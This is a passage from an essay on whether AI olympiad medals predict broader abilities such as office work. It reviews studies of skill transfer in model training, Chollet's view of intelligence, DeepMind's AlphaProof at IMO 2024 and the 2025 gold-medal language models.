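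Counting the tasks on which AI models score below a typical person is easier, because it requires only knowing which score is higher. The number seems to be falling. But researchers can count only the tasks they have tested, and developers can train on those tasks. Illingworth attributes the rapid progress on reading clocks to this. A picture of a clock has one right answer, and anyone can generate as many labelled pictures as they like. Nobody has recorded how exhausting a particular person's last two weeks were, so developers have little data for training an AI system to plan that person's next week, and no score to improve.

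The gaps that have closed are therefore a biased sample of all the gaps. Abstract puzzles and clock faces both had public benchmarks with human scores, and many office tasks have neither. A forecaster who extrapolates from the benchmarks may expect the remaining gaps to close too soon, while one who remembers only that AI could not read clocks in 2025 will expect them to last too long.

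## Whether training one skill improves others in AI models

Claim (c) is that training one of a model's abilities also improves the others, an effect researchers call transfer. If transfer is strong, the olympiad inference could still hold even though AI models have uneven abilities.

Correlations between scores can't show whether training one skill improves others, as Greg Burnham explains in the Epoch AI essay that describes the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. Suppose a developer's three latest models score 40, 60 and 80 in both mathematics and office work. In the deep world, the developer raised a single underlying ability twice. In the contingent world, the developer paid for separate training in each subject both times. The scores would differ between the two worlds only if the developer paid to train the first model in mathematics alone. Its mathematics score would then rise to 80 in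 either world, but its office work score would rise to 80 in the deep world and stay at 40 in the contingent one.

Burnham finds examples in the history of AI both of training that improved only one skill and of training that improved many. AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, was better than any person at the board game Go and could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to continue ordinary web text, yet they outdid specialised programs at many language tasks.

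Developers spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which they would hardly need in a purely deep world. Burnham considers this stronger evidence for the contingent world than the pattern in Claude's scores, but notes that training on such data might still transfer well. He suggests testing models on something unusual that they have not seen in training, to see whether the scores follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models have seen, and tests on which the best models do badly attract more attention, which would bias the choice of test.

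### Training on mathematics alone

A more direct method is to train a model on one subject and test it on others. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, began with more than 20 models that other developers had already trained to reason. They compared each with the model it started from, on mathematics, on other reasoning tasks such as programming and planning, and on tasks that need little reasoning, such as following exact instructions. They summarised the results in a Transferability Index:

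index = 100 × average relative gain outside mathematics / average relative gain in mathematics

A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the original score. An index of 100 means the other scores rose by the same proportion as the mathematics scores, and a negative index means the other scores fell.

The index depended mainly on whether developers had used reinforcement learning or supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often written by a stronger model. On the tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine fine-tuned models that had a published one and positive for five of the six reinforcement-learning models. But seven of the nine fine-tuned models, and none of the reinforcement-learning models, had started from versions that could already follow instructions well, so those seven had more to lose.

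Huan and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment. They took one base model, Qwen3-14B-Base from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained it on about 47,000 mathematics problems by each method. These are some of the scores, in percent:

| Test | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
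| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Following exact instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented facts (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning both greatly improved performance in mathematics, but fine-tuning badly damaged some other skills. One likely reason is that fine-tuning changes more of the model's behaviour. When Huan and colleagues asked for a resignation email, reinforcement learning had changed which words the model was likely to produce at 14 places in the text, and fine-tuning at 158. The words that fine-tuning had made more likely included "Wait" and "Alternatively", which are useful in a derivation but out of place in a resignation email.

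The reinforcement-learning model had an index of 80 for other reasoning and 29 for tasks that need little reasoning. Both figures are misleadingly high because each includes a test on which the base model scored very low, so its relative gain was very large. Among the other-reasoning tests, the planning score rose by 511 percent, while the other three scores rose by 7 to 37 percent. Without the planning test, the index for other reasoning would be about 15. Without a reading test on which the base model scored 10 percent, the index for tasks that need little reasoning would be about 5.

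Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the same base model on planning and measured 54.3 percent before any training, not 10.7. The huge gain in the earlier study therefore probably had more to do with how the test was run or scored than with planning. Cheng and colleagues also repeated the reinforcement learning on Huan's mathematics problems, with both the Qwen model and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. Mathematics improved in both, but other scores often moved in opposite directions:

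| Test | Change for Qwen, in points | Change for Gemma, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | +11.8 | −4.3 |
| Graduate-level science | +4.9 | −2.2 |
| Common sense about time | +13.5 | −8.4 |
| Using software tools | −8.2 | +9.3 |
| Following exact instructions | −6.6 | −1.2 |

Even for Qwen, scores for following instructions and spotting invented facts, which had risen slightly in Huan's experiment, each fell by more than six points in the repeat. A forecaster who knows only that a model has improved at mathematics can't be confident whether its other skills got better or worse.

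Cheng and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning mostly changes how often a model uses strategies it already has. On one programming problem, the Qwen model used three strategies in 16 attempts before the mathematics training and one afterwards. Over 240 questions, the average number of strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. This shift helps on other tasks that need the favoured strategy and hurts on those that need one that has become rare.

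More training on mathematics does not necessarily improve a model's performance in other subjects. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) tested a model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning on mathematics and reported that the model's gains in mathematics grew, while its average change in other subjects was negative throughout and got worse.

### Teaching a skill or drawing it out

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 problems from one of four subjects and tested it on all four. The table gives the gains in percentage points:

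| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 25.7 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 3.8 |
| Science | 20.8 | 27.3 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Logic | 24.2 | 13.4 | 76.6 | 3.4 |
| Puzzles | 18.2 | 18.5 | 12.8 | 26.7 |

The model's mathematics score rose whichever skill it practised. Practising logic problems about islanders who always lie or always tell the truth raised it almost as much as practising mathematics did. But practising mathematics raised the science score only a third as much as practising science did, and raised the logic and puzzle scores about an eighth as much as practising those skills directly. As in the mutualism simulation, scores can still be strongly correlated when transfer is this weak.

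Yang and colleagues suspect that the model's initial training included a lot of mathematics, so almost any practice in reasoning helped it use what it had learned. It had probably seen few puzzles of the kind they used, and had to learn those directly. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found a similar pattern across six subjects. Performance in mathematics, programming and science, which are common in initial training, improved readily with practice in other subjects.

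Some of the 25.7-point gain may not reflect better mathematics. The model scored about 40 percent at the start of Yang's experiment, but Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, measured 71.6 percent for the same base model on the same 500 problems. A model can lose marks by giving a correct answer in the wrong form or by running out of space, and almost any training may fix that. Yin and colleagues found that the base model lost only 1.8 percent of the marks by giving correct answers in the wrong form. In their experiment, training on mathematics raised the score by 8.2 points, nearly all because the model made fewer reasoning errors.

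Training on ordinary chat requests, with a second AI model scoring the answers, raised the same mathematics score by 7.6 points. Transfer from mathematics to chat was weaker. On a test of answers to everyday requests, the base model scored 4.3 percent. Training on mathematics raised this to 29.9 percent and training on chat raised it to 61.2 percent, so mathematics training produced a little under half the gain of chat training. About 1,000 practice requests were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and programming, while chat kept improving with more.

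A skill that appears after so little training was probably mostly there already. These experiments are therefore a poor guide to the leading models, whose developers have long since trained them to use the abilities they gained in initial training. Gemma, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, may be an example. It gained only 2 points on the same 500 problems from the mathematics training that gave the Qwen base model 12.

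### Training on tasks that resemble work

Office work usually involves many steps and several pieces of software, so experiments with agents are more relevant to it than exam questions are. Surge AI, a company that sells training environments, built a simulated customer-support department with 23 software tools and trained the model GLM 4.6 in it. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) report in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* that the model's success rate on new tasks in the simulation rose from 25.4 to 36.8 percent, and that it gained 4.5 to 7.4 points on three outside tests. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this result. The outside tests also involved using software tools, and one was set in retail customer service. Transfer between such similar jobs is believable, but it is little evidence about whether training in mathematics would improve office work.

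Training transfers less well to less similar tasks. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) trained agents in one simulated environment at a time, such as a science laboratory or a box-pushing game. The agents improved in that environment but often got worse in the others.

Two Chinese developers have published evidence from much larger models. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning on programming and web search alone did not improve scores on tests of using other software tools. Those scores did improve with training on 4,417 varied artificial tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget. According to Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), however, practice at repairing software in about 120,000 environments also improved performance in mathematics, general reasoning and other agent tasks.

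Yet Xiaomi did not rely on that transfer. The same report describes a "see-saw" effect, in which improving one skill makes others worse. To avoid it, Xiaomi trained separate specialist models for skills such as search, programming and mathematics, then trained a single model to imitate them all. This would have been unnecessary if training one skill were enough to produce the rest. The combined model matched or nearly matched the best specialist on most tests, but scored 6.3 points lower on one test of web research.

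### Skill that developers can buy

François Chollet, then a Google researcher and the creator of the ARC puzzles, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a feat is weaker evidence of general ability in a machine than in a person. He reasoned that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it in a limited number of hours, using an ability to learn that also works for other things. Their skill is therefore good evidence of that ability.

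A program can instead get the same skill from knowledge of the game that its developers build in, which Chollet calls priors, or from far more practice than any person could have. With enough of either, developers can give it as much skill as they like. In the extreme case, a program could store a good move for each of a vast number of situations in a video game, then look up the situation closest to the current one. It would play well but would have learned nothing useful for any other game.

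Chollet therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. To measure it, a tester has to account for the system's priors, how much it has practised, and how much the new tasks differ from those it practised. His example of skill gained through massive amounts of practice is OpenAI Five, which played the equivalent of 45,000 years of the video game Dota 2 and beat top players. Within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

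Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, made a similar comparison in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*). He described two hypothetical students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said that AI models are like the first student, only more so, because developers collect every competition problem and then generate more.

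A crude formula combines the two arguments: skill = efficiency × practice. If the students reach the same level, the second is 100 times as efficient, and efficiency is what carries over to their next jobs. An observer who sees only the competition result can't tell which student is more efficient. For people this matters little, since few have 10,000 hours to spare and even the first student has the basic abilities that people share, which an AI model may lack.

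Sutskever offered an analogy but no measurements, and not everyone accepts Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that efficient learning is all people mean by intelligence, but accepts that it is a sign of intelligence. Even on this weaker view, an olympiad medal is weaker evidence that a model can learn office work if more practice went into winning it.

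Chollet also claimed that neural networks generalise only to situations close to their training data, but this has held up less well. Training models on logic now improves their mathematics, and GPT-6 Astra has nearly mastered ARC-AGI-3, a successor to Chollet's own puzzles. By his standard, that result is less impressive the more OpenAI had trained the model on similar tasks.

### Whether broad training produces generality

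Patel replied to Sutskever that if practice at competitions does not produce a programmer with good judgment, developers can add practice at building good applications, and then at everything else. He also suggested that a model's initial training on text may resemble 10,000 hours of practice at many things at once. Sutskever agreed that the amount of text is staggering, but said that a 15-year-old who has seen a tiny fraction of it knows less than a model but understands what they know more deeply.

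Some evidence suggests that varied training helps a model generalise, as well as adding individual skills. Pang and Wang (2026), in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, trained a model to find several inputs that would make a short program produce a given output. The model reached about 90 percent accuracy, usually by working backwards step by step. On harder versions of the task, it often abandoned this method and tried whole answers one after another until it ran out of space. On programs that changed the length of the text, its accuracy was 6 percent.

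Pang and Wang then trained another model on a mix of problems, half of which had only one correct input. These single-answer problems were less like the final test, which asked for several inputs, and were not clearly harder. Yet the second model worked backwards almost twice as often as the first on the harder versions and got many more of them right. The single-answer problems seem to have taught it to rely on the better method. DeepSeek's varied tasks may have had a similar effect, although they were also closer to the tool-use tests than programming and search were.

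Broad training can also work without any transfer. A developer who trains a model separately on 1,000 kinds of office task gets a model that can do all of them, and an employer may not care how the model learned them. Burnham sees no obvious limit to this strategy as long as investment continues.

But transfer affects when other skills improve. Without it, office skills improve when developers start training models on office tasks, which could be before the medal or years after it.

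None of these experiments trained a model on olympiad proofs and then tested it on a job. Most used models far smaller than the leading ones, and nearly all the tests had short answers that a program could check. Their results support some transfer between related skills, particularly when a model has already learned the second skill from text. For distant skills, the effect is small and can be negative. If training on mathematics helped with office work as much as it helped with logic in Yang's experiment, it would give about an eighth of the gain from training on office work directly. A forecaster would then learn more from which office tasks a developer had trained its model on than from the model's olympiad medal.

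## The 2024 Mathematical Olympiad and its specialised systems

In July 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year before AI systems reached gold. Very few people can do that, yet neither system could do anything outside mathematics. They are a clear counterexample to the idea that an AI capable of an impressive feat must also have the ordinary abilities of a person who can do the same.

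### The contest

Each country can send up to six contestants to the IMO, all under 20 and not yet at university. On each of two consecutive days, contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems without a calculator. The problems come from algebra, geometry, number theory and combinatorics, which deals with counting and arrangements. Each problem is worth seven points, for a maximum of 42, and full marks require a complete proof. Each day usually has an easy, a medium and a hard problem, in that order.

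About half the contestants win medals, with roughly one gold for every two silvers and three bronzes. The score needed for each medal therefore changes from year to year. IMO's *Results* gives the gold cut-off as 24 points in 2021, 29 in 2024 and 35 in 2025. A score of 28 would have won gold in 2021 but only bronze in 2022.

Evan Chen, an olympiad coach, rates the difficulty of each problem on the Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS). The scale runs from 0 to 60 in steps of 5, but in practice IMO problems fall between 5 and 50. Chen (2025) writes in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)* that 25 is the lowest rating at which members of the best national teams might have trouble. Chen's ratings for problems from 2000 to 2024 averaged about 10 for the easy problems, 24 for the medium and 38 for the hard.

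Chen stresses that the ratings are personal opinions. Writing as vEnhance (2024), in *MOHS was a mistake*, Chen even advised advanced students to stop using the scale because it had caused endless arguments. The number of contestants who solved each problem provides a second measure, which Bajnok, Berman and Treviño (2025), in *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad*, give for 2024:

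| Problem | Subject | MOHS rating | Full marks, out of 609 contestants | Solved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | 5 | 413 | AlphaProof |
| 2 | Number theory | 25 | 156 | AlphaProof |
| 3 | Combinatorics | 45 | 8 | Neither system |
| 4 | Geometry | 10 | 393 | AlphaGeometry 2 |
| 5 | Combinatorics | 35 | 154 | Neither system |
| 6 | Algebra | 40 | 5 | AlphaProof |

### How AlphaProof searched for proofs

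Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. The company published AlphaProof's method in *Nature* in November 2025.

AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. To train it, DeepMind first used a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. Some translations were wrong, but this did little harm because AlphaProof could still practise on the mistranslated problems.

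AlphaProof then spent weeks trying to prove or disprove millions of statements. It used AlphaZero, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that had earlier mastered chess and Go. Burnham's Lemmata blog post *alphaproof and the imo* compares each new line of a proof to a move in a game. A neural network estimates which moves are promising, a search program follows those moves further ahead, and the system wins if Lean accepts the finished proof. Each win adjusts the network to make similar moves more likely in later proofs.

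For the olympiad itself, the process had four steps:

1. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, since a translation error would have given AlphaProof the wrong problem.
2. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, Gemini proposed many possible answers.
3. AlphaProof searched for a proof or disproof of each resulting statement.
4. When it got stuck, it generated variations of the problem, practised on those, and tried again with the adjusted network.

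Some readers suspected that DeepMind had supplied the answers, because the published Lean statements included them. Eric Wieser, a member of the AlphaProof team, confirmed on the Lean community's chat site that the original statements had a blank where the answer belonged (*IMO results from Google DeepMind*, Wieser, 2024).

### How AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem

Many geometry proofs become routine once someone adds the right point to the diagram. Suppose a triangle ABC has equal sides AB and AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. Adding the midpoint M of BC and joining it to A splits the triangle in two. The halves have three pairs of equal sides, so their corresponding angles are equal, including those at B and C.

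AlphaGeometry 2 divides this work between two programs. A symbolic engine applies a fixed list of rules to the diagram until it can deduce nothing new. If that does not produce a proof, a language model adds points to the diagram, such as M, and the engine runs again. For problem 4, the language model added a point that formed a right angle with two corners of the triangle. This created several pairs of similar triangles, and the engine completed the proof. The system finished 19 seconds after receiving the translated problem.

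In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) describe training the language model without any problems written by people. A program drew random diagrams, the engine deduced every fact it could, and the program then worked backwards from each fact to the points needed to prove it. This produced about 300 million theorems with proofs.

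Chervonyi and colleagues translated the geometry problems from 25 years of olympiads into 50 tasks. AlphaGeometry 2 solved 42 of them, slightly more than the paper's figure of 40.9 for an average gold medallist. Its engine alone solved 16. Two general-purpose models trained to reason, OpenAI's o1 and a version of Gemini, solved none.

### One point short of gold

The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, both former IMO gold medallists, marked the proofs by the contest's rules. The two systems together got full marks on four problems and nothing on the other two, for a total of 28, a silver-medal score. Gold required 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached. According to Lemmata, the DeepMind team thought AlphaProof might be close to earning the one point it needed for gold through partial progress on problem 3. They let it run for an extra day, without success.

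The mix of problems also mattered. Chen's table lists two geometry problems in 18 of the 25 years from 2000 to 2024, but only one in 2024. The 2024 contest also had two hard combinatorics problems. Burnham notes in an article for Epoch AI (2025) that only three of the ten contests up to 2024 had two combinatorics problems at least as hard as problem 5. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might well have won gold, so we can learn little about them from the colour of the medal.

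The systems exceeded the contestants' time limit. DeepMind reports that they solved one problem within minutes and took up to three days over the others. Three days is 16 times as long as a contestant has for three problems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard joked in Wieser's discussion that the students would also have solved far more problems with three days for each. Epoch AI's article gives the extra time little weight because engineers can usually make such a system faster later. Buzzard's point is a good reason to qualify any description of the result as a silver medal, but the extra time is not evidence about whether the systems had any other abilities.

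### An unusual 28 points

A member of the British team also scored 28, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2024 results* (2024), but by solving problems 1, 2, 4 and 5, the four that most contestants find easiest. The AI systems missed problem 5 but solved problem 6, which only five contestants solved.

Problem 5 requires almost no school mathematics. A snail has to cross a grid with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, and no column has more than one. Meeting a monster sends the snail back to the start, but it remembers where the monster was. The task is to find how many attempts the snail needs to be sure of getting across.

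The answer is three attempts. On the first, the snail searches the second row to find the monster there. If that monster is not at the edge, the snail can pass it on the left or the right and then return to the monster's column, which has no other monsters. Only a monster in the third row could block either route, and that row has just one, so at least one route is safe. If the monster is at the edge, a different search also works within three attempts.

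AlphaProof made no progress on this problem. Lemmata reports that the DeepMind team took more than a day just to state it in Lean, because a strategy that depends on what the snail has learned is awkward to express formally. The right answer, 3, may not have been among the roughly 100 candidates. When Burnham asked another language model for 300 likely answers, its list did not include 3.

Problem 6 concerns functions that satisfy at least one of two equations for every pair of numbers. People usually solve it by proving general properties, such as that the function never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the equations repeatedly and worked through a very long list of cases. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' marking guide takes this approach. The proof is correct, but it does not show the insight that a person would probably need to solve the problem in the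 time allowed.

About 30 times as many contestants solved problem 5 as problem 6. This ratio exaggerates the difference in difficulty, because many contestants run out of time before a day's last problem. Chen rates the two only one step apart. Still, human difficulty was a poor guide even within a single mathematics contest, since a forecaster relying on it would have expected a system that could solve problem 6 to do well on problem 5.

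### Ordinary abilities the systems lacked

AlphaProof's proving system could not reliably start from the question as contestants read it, and it did not explain its proofs in ordinary language. Members of the team added the comments in the published versions. One mathematician in Wieser's discussion noticed that the proof of problem 2 began with a pointless induction on the number 12. Lean accepted the step because it was valid, and the contest's scoring does not reward elegance.

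AlphaProof could not have answered a customer's email, kept a calendar or checked an invoice. Gemini could attempt such tasks, but it contributed to the olympiad result only through supporting jobs such as suggesting answers. DeepMind also tried a Gemini-based system on the problems stated in ordinary language, but gave no score and said only that the results showed "great promise".

General-purpose language models could draft an email or summarise a document, but Burnham found before the 2025 contest that the best ones he tested could solve only the easiest of the 2024 problems. AlphaProof had the opposite profile, so in a group that included it and these models, olympiad skill and office skill would have correlated negatively. At least for systems of different kinds, this contradicts premise 3, that abilities which go together in people also go together in AI systems.

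### Why olympiad problems suited specialised systems

Lean can check with near certainty whether a proof is correct. AlphaProof could therefore make a vast number of bad attempts at a problem, because it needed only one correct proof. It could also learn from its own successes without a person marking them. No program can judge a reply to an angry customer with comparable certainty.

Practice problems were also plentiful. DeepMind could translate existing competition problems, generate geometry theorems from random diagrams and create variations of a problem that AlphaProof had not yet solved. Buzzard pointed out that olympiad problems need only a small, well-defined list of techniques, and never calculus or group theory, a branch of algebra that students usually learn at university.

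Geometry has a further weakness, which is that algebra can often replace insight. A classical theorem states that the lines from any point on a circle to the two ends of a diameter meet at a right angle. Put the ends of the diameter at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), and a third point (x, y) on the circle x² + y² = 1. The lines from the third point to the ends are perpendicular if

(−1 − x)(1 − x) + y² = 0

Multiplying out the left side gives x² + y² − 1, which is zero for every point on the circle. The proof needs no extra points and hardly any thought about the diagram.

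Wu's method, which long predates modern language models, turns this kind of calculation into a general procedure. In *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) combined the method with older rule-based methods and solved 21 of 30 olympiad geometry problems without a neural network. The first version of AlphaGeometry had solved 25 of the 30.

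Even choosing the extra points may take less insight than it seems. In *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025), a program that added points at random also solved 25 of the 30 problems, just below the average gold medallist's 25.9. A version that chose points by simple rules of thumb solved 28. It also solved the 2024 geometry problem in under 20 seconds, about as fast as AlphaGeometry 2. A person would need considerable talent and years of training to solve that many problems, but a computer can solve them with a fast deduction engine and many guesses.

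The 2024 results fit this explanation. The systems solved every algebra, number theory and geometry problem, including one of the two hardest in the contest, but failed both combinatorics problems. Combinatorics problems tend to be harder to state formally and to have fewer standard techniques. Six problems are too few to prove the explanation, but it accounts for the results better than how hard the problems are for humans.

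### Did anyone take AlphaProof for a general system?

Informed observers mostly did not infer general ability from the result. On the day of the announcement, Buzzard called the olympiad "child's play compared to research mathematics", and another mathematician compared AlphaProof to AlphaZero playing against Lean. Burnham wrote for Epoch AI that AlphaProof only solved mathematics problems, and that we could learn little about AI in general from a system as specialised as AlphaGeometry 2. Nobody in these discussions predicted that AlphaProof would soon do office work.

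So the case is weak evidence that experts make the mistake. But the experts avoided it because they knew how the systems worked. DeepMind began its announcement by describing the promise of artificial general intelligence, and a reader who knew only that an AI had reached silver-medal level could easily have imagined a system with much broader abilities.

Some experts extrapolated within mathematics, with more success. Gowers told the *New York Times* that if DeepMind could solve some hard olympiad problems, a useful research tool could not be far away. Buzzard was more pessimistic, because research mathematics is not limited to a short list of techniques. AI models have since helped to solve long-open problems, as Gowers expected. His forecast was sound partly because research mathematics shares important features with the olympiad, including proofs that a computer can check.

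A defender of the olympiad inference can limit it to general-purpose language models, such as those that reached gold-medal level in 2025. AlphaProof is not evidence against this narrower version. But anyone who uses the narrower version must first show that the system is general-purpose, which requires evidence from tasks other than the olympiad.

Limiting the inference this way does not help a forecaster predict when AI will first achieve a feat, because nobody knows beforehand whether a general-purpose model or a specialised system will achieve it first. In early 2024, someone who expected no olympiad medal until AI was competent at office work would have missed the possibility that a specialised system would reach that standard first, even if they would have recognised AlphaProof's limits on reading how it worked.

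## The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad and its language models

The AI systems that reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 were language models. Such models can also draft emails, write programs and summarise documents, whereas AlphaProof could only prove theorems. The developers of the 2025 systems said that the methods behind the result were general-purpose. The 2025 score therefore looked like much better evidence about ordinary work than the 2024 score.

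### What Google DeepMind and OpenAI did

Google DeepMind used an experimental version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini explores several lines of reasoning at once and combines them. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model read the official problem statements and wrote its proofs in ordinary language, within the students' time limit. It fully solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, scoring 35 points out of 42, the cut-off for gold. The Olympiad's coordinators marked the proofs by the criteria they use for students. They confirmed that the answers were correct, but did not check the model or how DeepMind had run it.

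OpenAI got the same score on the same five problems with an unnamed experimental model. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) reproduces the announcement by the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei. The model worked in two sessions of four and a half hours each, without tools or internet access. OpenAI hired three former medallists to mark the proofs instead of taking part in the IMO's marking. They marked each proof independently and then agreed on every score. OpenAI also published the proofs so that any mathematician could check them.

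Neither company has fully explained its methods. DeepMind trained its model with extra reinforcement learning on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving, and gave it a collection of high-quality solutions to mathematics problems and general hints on approaching olympiad problems. OpenAI's core team of three spent about two months on the final stage of the work, according to the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*. The team let the model reason for hours instead of minutes, ran a lot of computation in parallel, and used new reinforcement-learning techniques for tasks whose answers are hard to check.

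Because the models computed in parallel, the time limit constrained them less than it does a student. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that students would score much higher if six of them could share their progress on a problem, or if their team leader could submit only the best of six solutions. This is a good reason not to rank the models against the contestants, but it hardly weakens the evidence that the models can do olympiad mathematics, since someone who can't would not produce five correct proofs under any of these conditions.

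### What "general-purpose" meant

Noam Brown, another member of the OpenAI team, contrasted the result with earlier AI successes in Go, poker and the board game Diplomacy, each of which took researchers years of work on a system that did little else. He said the new system "isn't an IMO-specific model". The team had avoided Lean, the language in which AlphaProof wrote its proofs, because people can reason informally about far more of the world than they can formalise.

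This was mainly a claim about the training method. When the interviewer asked whether being great at competition mathematics makes a model great at everything else, Wei said the team had been developing general reinforcement learning techniques and was excited to apply them in other domains. Brown added that building the techniques into OpenAI's other models would take time. Neither said that the model's skill at proofs had already made it better at other things.

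A general method can produce a narrow system. AlphaZero's method worked for both chess and Go, but a program trained on one game could not play the other. OpenAI's claim therefore supports premise 4 of the olympiad inference (developers can soon close the remaining gaps) more than premise 3 (abilities that go together in people also go together in machines). If the method works on tasks that are hard to check, developers can try it on office tasks, but they still have to train a system on those tasks.

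Some evidence soon emerged that the methods carried over to another subject. In September 2025, an advanced version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached gold-medal level at the world finals of a university programming contest. Lin and Cheng (2025), in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*, write that this result built directly on the olympiad work. But programming contests, like the olympiad, set short, self-contained problems, and a computer can check the answers.

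### Burnham's case that the result showed little

Greg Burnham, who had analysed AlphaProof's results the year before, argued in Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (August 2025) that the gold medals revealed little about progress. He blamed bad luck with the problems. On Evan Chen's difficulty scale, the five solved problems were rated between 5 and 25, and the sixth was rated 50. Since 2000, only one other olympiad had five or more problems rated 25 or below, and only two other problems were rated 50.

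A rough calculation shows why such a paper distinguishes poorly between systems. Suppose a system's chance of solving a problem is 1 / (1 + e^((difficulty − ability)/5)), with difficulty and ability both on Chen's scale. This is the item response formula from earlier, where the 5 is a made-up value that sets how gradually the chance falls as problems get harder.

| Ability of the system | Chance of solving exactly the first five problems of 2025 | Chance of solving a problem rated 40 |
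|---|---|---|
| 35 | 77% | 27% |
| 40 | 81% | 50% |
| 45 | 71% | 73% |

A moderately good system and a much better one would both usually have scored 35 points. A single problem rated 40 would have distinguished between them much better. AlphaProof had solved a problem with that rating in 2024, so the 2025 result could not show whether language models had matched AlphaProof.

Burnham also argued that earlier systems were already close to this level. In May 2025, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad, which has the same format as the IMO. A professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, claimed gold-medal performance from the public model Gemini 2.5 Pro, without further training, by organising its attempts more carefully, though Burnham noted that nobody had independently verified this. The company Harmonic solved the same five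 problems with a system that, like AlphaProof, writes formal proofs.

He then looked at the problems and found that the five solved ones could mostly be done with the obvious approach. Problem 3, the hardest of them for people, concerns functions f for which f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all positive whole numbers a and b. Since the condition holds for every pair, a contestant can learn a lot by substituting particular numbers. Setting b = a shows that f(a) must divide aᵃ, because it already divides the other term. Substituting prime numbers soon shows that, apart from one simple case, every value of f is a power of 2. The models' proofs used much the same steps as Chen's.

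Problem 6 has no such path. Contestants had to find the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2,025 × 2,025 grid while leaving exactly one square uncovered in each row and column. If the uncovered squares lie along the diagonal, each row needs one tile on each side of its uncovered square, except the first and last rows, which need only one tile each. That takes 2 × 2,025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. A cleverer arrangement needs only 2,112, and contestants also had to prove that no arrangement needs fewer. Burnham inferred from the marks that no language model had found even the right number.

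### Public models and human difficulty

*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), a project that tests AI models on new competitions as soon as the problems appear, provides the best check on Burnham's argument. People marked the proofs of six models that were already public or soon became so. For each answer, a model wrote 32 proofs and compared them in a knockout tournament to choose which to submit. The table gives average marks out of 7 over four such answers. GPT-5 came out after the contest.

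| Problem | Subject | Chen's rating | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Each gold-level model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 5.0 | 1.8 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 3.3 | 5.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Total (after rounding) | | | 13.3 | 16.0 | 35 |

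The other four models scored between 2.9 and 7.0 points in total. A bronze medal required 19, so none of the six would have won a medal. One of the markers looked at some of the unselected proofs and estimated that, without the tournament, the models would have scored below 10 percent.

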